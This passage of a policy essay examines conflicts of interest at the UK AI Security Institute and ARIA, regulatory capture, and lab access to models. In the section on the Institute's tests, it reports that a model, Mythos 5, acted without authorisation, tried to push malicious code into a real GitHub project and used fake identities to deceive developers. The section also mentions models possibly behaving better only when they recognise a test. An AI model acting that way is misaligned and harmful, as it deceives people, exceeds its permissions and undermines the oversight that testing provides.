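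That defence covered Clifford's decisions but largely left out his access to information. Tom Darling, who runs a campaign group on AI, argued in openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's Sovereign AI* that Clifford, as ARIA's chair, had access to confidential information about British companies that Anthropic might want to buy. Recusing himself from ARIA's dealings with Anthropic would not remove that problem.

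Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister on 4 September. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she called the arrangement "a clear conflict of interest" and asked four questions about it. Two days later, Clifford decided to resign. Jones (2026), in *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*, quoted him as saying he did not want the new job to distract from ARIA's work. Clifford agreed to stay until 6 November while ministers looked for a successor.

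McDonald (2026), the science minister, replied to Onwurah on 18 September. Officials had known about the Anthropic job since 31 July, more than a month before the public did, and had agreed mitigations with the Interim Permanent Secretary in August.

| Onwurah's question | McDonald's reply |
|---|---|
| What safeguards protected confidence in ARIA's independence? | Clifford would stay out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic. During the transition, ARIA would also agree no partnerships with the company and would report to the ministry every two weeks |
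| What assessment did officials make before letting him keep the post? | They considered whether mitigations could deal with actual and perceived conflicts, under the code for board members. McDonald did not include the assessment |
| What would prevent Anthropic from getting valuable information? | Clifford must keep sensitive government information confidential and must not use what he learned at ARIA to Anthropic's advantage |
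| Could a conflict be too serious to manage through recusal? | No direct answer |

The ban on using information went further than Hogarth's published promise, which covers only sharing it. Yet the government had been willing to let a full-time Anthropic executive chair a public research funder, and changed course only after he resigned. The last question in the table therefore matters most, because without an answer nobody outside government knows what kind of conflict, if any, officials would have refused to accept.

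The Business and Trade Committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026) pressed the business secretary on similar points. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, asked him to publish the assessment and say whether the government would review its rules on moves between senior policy jobs and technology companies. McDonald told Onwurah that he had asked officials for options to strengthen how his ministry manages conflicts, which is narrower than the review Byrne asked about.

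Darling wanted a legally binding cooling-off period for policymakers who join companies affected by their work. Clifford stopped advising the Prime Minister at the end of July 2025, so a one-year ban starting then would have expired before he announced the Anthropic job. To stop him, the ban would have had to last longer or also cover his post at ARIA.

Clifford's seat on the Institute's advisory board received less attention. DSIT listed his membership as "ongoing" in February 2025, but neither Onwurah nor McDonald mentioned it in their letters, and the mitigations McDonald described covered only ARIA. Clifford may have left the board well before he agreed to join Anthropic. If he had not, he was still an adviser to the Institute while preparing to work for a company whose models it tests.

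## Is company expertise worth the risk of regulatory capture?

Hiring from AI companies brings conflicts of interest into the Institute, so the government needs a good reason to do it. Hogarth gave one when he spoke to the Communications and Digital Committee in September 2023. His case comes down to four claims:

1. Private companies build the most capable AI models.
2. If the government cannot test those models, it has to let the companies mark "their own homework".
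3. Testing them takes people who know how to build and adapt such models.
4. Many of those people work at the companies, so the government has to recruit there.

Hogarth said that brilliant academics such as Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had moved to the private sector, where they could get the money and computing power their research needed. OpenAI had run its own safety tests on GPT-4 and published a summary. Hogarth thought that the company had made an earnest effort, but that companies could not keep assessing themselves with a technology this powerful.

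The government had little AI expertise of its own. When Hogarth arrived, DSIT had only one researcher with a background in machine learning, who had dropped out of a PhD to advise the Secretary of State. After 11 weeks the Taskforce had ten experts. Hogarth said people like them could earn ten times as much by staying in the private sector.

### What the Institute's tests have found

The Institute now has a testing record to compare with these claims. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of AI governance, cites the Institute's Frontier AI Trends Report, in which testers documented models completing cyber-security tasks at the level of professionals with over ten years' experience.

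A more alarming result came out in October 2026. Radar Digital's *Mythos 5 acted without authorization in 9 of 43 AISI tests* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had acted without authorisation in 9 of 43 tests. The model tried to insert malicious code into a real project on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and invented identities to persuade the developers to accept it.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the Institute agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but disagreed about why newer models behaved better. The newer models may have been trained better, or they may have recognised that they were being tested, in which case they might behave worse in ordinary use.

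These results are good evidence that the Institute can find serious problems and is willing to disagree with a lab about them. They are weaker evidence for hiring from labs, because academics or security specialists on the same team may have done the crucial work. The model also reached real developers during a test, so either the Institute's containment failed or its testers accepted that risk.

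### Was the expertise really missing?

Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, gave evidence alongside Hogarth and said he felt "a little annoyed" to hear that government lacked expertise. He had worked with government for seven years, partly on the AI Council, an expert advisory body that ministers had disbanded two months earlier. He also pointed to the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI, and to two university research programmes that had each received £30 million.

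Lawrence had a point, because Hogarth had counted the researchers inside one ministry and left out the advisers and universities that ministers could call on. But advising ministers is different from testing an unreleased model. Jean Innes, the incoming head of the Alan Turing Institute, told the same hearing that most cutting-edge work was happening in industrial labs and that government needed a "step change". Moez Draief of Mozilla.ai, an AI company, later told the committee that the skills people gained by working on commercial models were often the ones AI safety needed most.

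Lawrence's career also makes it hard to separate public from company expertise. He drew on his earlier machine learning work at Amazon in his evidence, and he holds a professorship named after DeepMind.

Baroness Harding, a member of the committee, objected instead that the Taskforce's advisory board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society. She thought Hogarth was building a "single-discipline" team, and reminded him that Mary Warnock, who led the inquiry behind Britain's embryo research law, was a philosopher and not a biologist. Hogarth asked for patience, since he was 11 weeks into the job, and pointed to the security officials on the board and to Helen Stokes-Lampard, a practising GP.

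Despite Harding's objection, the institute still needs people who understand the models. A machine learning researcher can measure how often a model gives dangerous instructions, but has no special authority on how much danger the public should accept or which harms to test for first. Hogarth's argument therefore supports hiring some people from the labs, but leaves open how many to hire and whether they should hold the most senior technical posts.

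### How hiring could lead to capture

The Lords committee's report *Large language models and generative AI* describes several routes to regulatory capture. Companies might lobby for rules that suit them. Officials without technical knowledge might come to rely on a narrow pool of private-sector experts when they write policy and standards. Groupthink could have a similar effect, because people who share assumptions may not notice what they have missed. Any of these could produce rules that favour a few companies, for example by making it harder for new competitors to enter the market.

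Suppose former employees of a large lab design a safety test modelled on one their old employer already runs. The lab passes at almost no extra cost, while a start-up has to spend millions of pounds to build the same systems. This could happen even if the test is good.

In 2023, ministers disbanded two advisory bodies, the AI Council in July and the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation in September, while the Taskforce set up a new board of experts in AI and national security. Viscount Camrose, then the AI minister, said the government had closed the old bodies because it needed to be more agile. Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist, told the committee that the government had "pivoted" into a "tunnel of safety and security risks". These changes fit the committee's concern about a narrow pool of experts, but they are not evidence that AI companies caused them.

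AI is also an easy field to capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists three conditions that increase the risk: rapid innovation, companies that know more than their regulators, and money concentrated in a few firms. The Institute exists partly to fix the second, so hiring from labs can reduce the risk of capture as well as increase it.

### Who was warning about capture?

Lawrence told the committee there was "a very serious danger of regulatory capture". He was talking about large technology companies that wanted to keep their models closed to outside developers, not about the Taskforce's staff.

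Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, warned against letting large AI businesses form a "government-protected cartel" on the basis of speculative risks. The firm invests in AI start-ups, which would benefit from lighter rules. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies but has no AI product to sell, feared that large companies would distract policymakers with "far-off, improbable risks".

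The committee also cited a September 2023 Politico article, "How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans", for the complaint that talk of catastrophe drew attention away from copyright, bias and unreliable models. Selling shares would not address that complaint, because it concerns government advisers' beliefs.

Some of those who warned of regulatory capture stood to gain from the accusation. When the committee said that concern about capture was mounting, it cited written evidence from Andreessen Horowitz, the technology company NquiringMinds, and OpenUK, which promotes open technology. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) includes all three in its examples of accusations that seem to serve the accuser's own interests. A post on the forum LessWrong calls it *reverse regulatory capture* when an industry complains of capture to avoid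 regulation.

There is also some doubt that large technology companies want rules that shut out competitors. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that they have rarely lobbied for such rules in recent decades. The paper also argues against a central government regulator, and that argument is stronger if groups other than technology companies might try to sway one. It names teachers, doctors and lawyers among those groups.

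### What researchers have found

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. Most of the experts were in the United States, and none worked for a company developing general-purpose AI. The lead researcher showed them a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most.

The researchers define capture as industry influence that leads to a policy outcome against the public interest. Neither influence nor a bad policy is enough on its own. Most interviewees did not think US AI policy was captured, although many worried about how much influence the industry had.

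| Channel of influence | Interviews that identified it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting (influence over which issues policymakers consider) | 15 |
| Advocacy | 13 |
| Academic capture (influence through researchers) | 10 |
| Information management | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status (deference to prestigious people) | 7 |
| Media capture | 7 |

The researchers studied the "revolving door" between government and industry, but it is not on this list. Deference to prestigious people is on the list, and it could easily occur in an institute that recruits famous scientists. Most interviewees feared that capture would produce weak rules or none, whereas the Lords committee's example was rules that keep competitors out. For the Institute, a softened finding about a dangerous model may therefore be a more realistic worry than an expensive test that only large labs can pass.

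The study is small and concerns American policy, and the table may have prompted some answers. One of the study's recommendations is to develop more technical expertise inside government, which the Institute was trying to do.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, were more critical of the industry. They read 100 news articles published around four events, including the AI summit at Bletchley Park, and found 249 cases that fitted known patterns of corporate capture. The most common involved claims such as "regulation stifles innovation", along with breaches or disputed readings of existing laws. The cases are reported behaviour from across the AI industry and don't show that 249 decisions were captured. The Institute, by contrast, has warned about dangerous models, which makes it harder to argue that regulation is unnecessary.

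### Two defences of the Institute

The Institute could suffer regulatory capture even though it makes no rules. Its lack of rule-making power limits the damage a biased tester could do, but if testers play down a danger, Parliament may pass a weaker law, or none. The Lords committee evidently saw this risk, since it asked for protections against capture in the Institute as well as in DSIT.

A better defence of hiring from AI companies is that former employees are harder to mislead than outsiders. They may know which tests a lab runs before a release, which results it tends to leave out and how it could make a model look safer than it is. An academic who has never worked at a lab might not know to ask about these things.

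Inside knowledge is a strong reason to have some former lab employees on the team, but it helps more against deception than against shared assumptions, such as faith in safeguards they helped to design. It also goes out of date as labs change their methods. People who accept a tenth of the pay are probably not doing it to please a company, but many of them may have similar views about AI risk, which makes groupthink more likely. There appears to be no published comparison of how former lab employees and other testers perform, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

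### Dependence on companies for access

Even an institute with no former lab employees would still need the labs to provide their models. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) points out that outside evaluations usually happen because a company has agreed to them or paid for them, and that the company controls the terms either way. Because the Institute is publicly funded, it doesn't need the labs' money, but it still depends on their goodwill.

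The Institute can easily lose access to companies' models. In September 2026 Anthropic did not give it Mythos 5.1, the first time the company had left the Institute out of pre-release testing, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Reports then suggested that the Institute would not get to test the new models either, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026).

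The pressure came from Washington. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was already deciding which companies could use new models from the two labs. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked both labs to withhold new models from the Institute until the US government had tested them. A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems first (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The White House had dropped the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report covered in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026).

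There is no public evidence that either lab held back a model because it disliked the Institute's findings, so the dispute is not an example of capture. The Institute's links to the labs did not protect it either. Leung, who had come from OpenAI, was still the Institute's chief technology officer when the White House made its request. This weakens the argument for hiring from labs to keep their cooperation.

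The dispute became public because journalists reported it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* had noted in April 2026 that when a lab refuses access before a release, nobody has to tell Parliament or the public. If a lab withdraws because of a critical finding, outsiders may not learn that it did, let alone why.

### What evidence would capture leave?

Capture of the Institute could leave several kinds of evidence. None of the public evidence so far establishes it.

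| Possible sign | Public evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Testers soften a finding after a lab objects | No known case. The Institute disagreed with Anthropic about why newer models behaved better |
| Testers are gentler with their former employers | No known case, and apparently no published comparison |
| Ministers adopt rules that suit the large labs | The UK has no binding law on frontier models. Labs may prefer that, but nothing public links it to the Institute's staff |
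| The Institute avoids subjects that embarrass labs | It has not worked on bias since 2025, when ministers narrowed its remit to security |

The last sign is the closest to the critics' prediction that catastrophic risks would crowd out problems such as bias. But ministers made the change openly and for their own political reasons. The Institute also kept testing for dangers that embarrass labs, including the behaviour of Mythos 5.

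The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring. An outsider would need to see an early draft, the company's comments and the final version to detect a softened finding. A decision not to run a test might leave no document.

### Would the proposed safeguards work?

The Lords committee called the risk of capture "real and growing" but still wanted closer links with industry. In *Large language models and generative AI* it suggested four safeguards for DSIT and regulators:

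- **Measuring the effect of new policies and standards on competition.** This could expose rules that favour large labs, but would not detect a lenient test report.
- **Asking outsiders and "red teams" to challenge policy.** A red team is a group whose job is to attack a plan and find its flaws. This is the most direct remedy for groupthink, provided that its members do not all come from the same few companies.
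- **Training officials in the technology.** Better-informed officials would depend less on outside experts, though training takes years and AI changes quickly.
- **Publishing proposed standards and benchmarks for consultation.** Small companies and academics could then object to a test that suits one lab. The Institute would have to keep some test questions secret, or labs could train their models to pass.

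The committee also recommended appointing ethicists and social scientists as advisers to the Institute, which would answer Harding's objection. None of these measures would give the Institute a right to test a model, so the committee also wanted mandatory safety tests for high-risk models. It warned that "relying on voluntary commitments from a few firms would be naïve". The dispute of September 2026 supports that warning, although a British law might not have overcome a request from the White House.

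The government's response had little substance. When the committee asked Camrose what DSIT was doing about capture, he talked about removing barriers for smaller companies but did not propose stronger governance. Donelan's later reply relied on staff declaring their conflicts, which does little to prevent groupthink and doesn't address access. Parliament has still not made testing mandatory.

Financial auditors face a similar problem and have stricter rules. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that organisations that audit AI companies adopt some of these rules, including public registers of conflicts and cooling-off periods for people who move between an auditor and a company it audits. It also notes that many frontier AI experts own shares in the companies, so a ban on hiring shareholders would exclude many good candidates. Requiring new hires to sell their shares would be more practical.

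A long cooling-off period before joining the Institute would make recruits much less valuable, because their knowledge of a lab is most useful when it is fresh. The Institute could instead hire them immediately and keep them off tests of their former employer's models for a year or two. With more than 100 technical staff, it could probably do this for most researchers, though not for a chief scientist.
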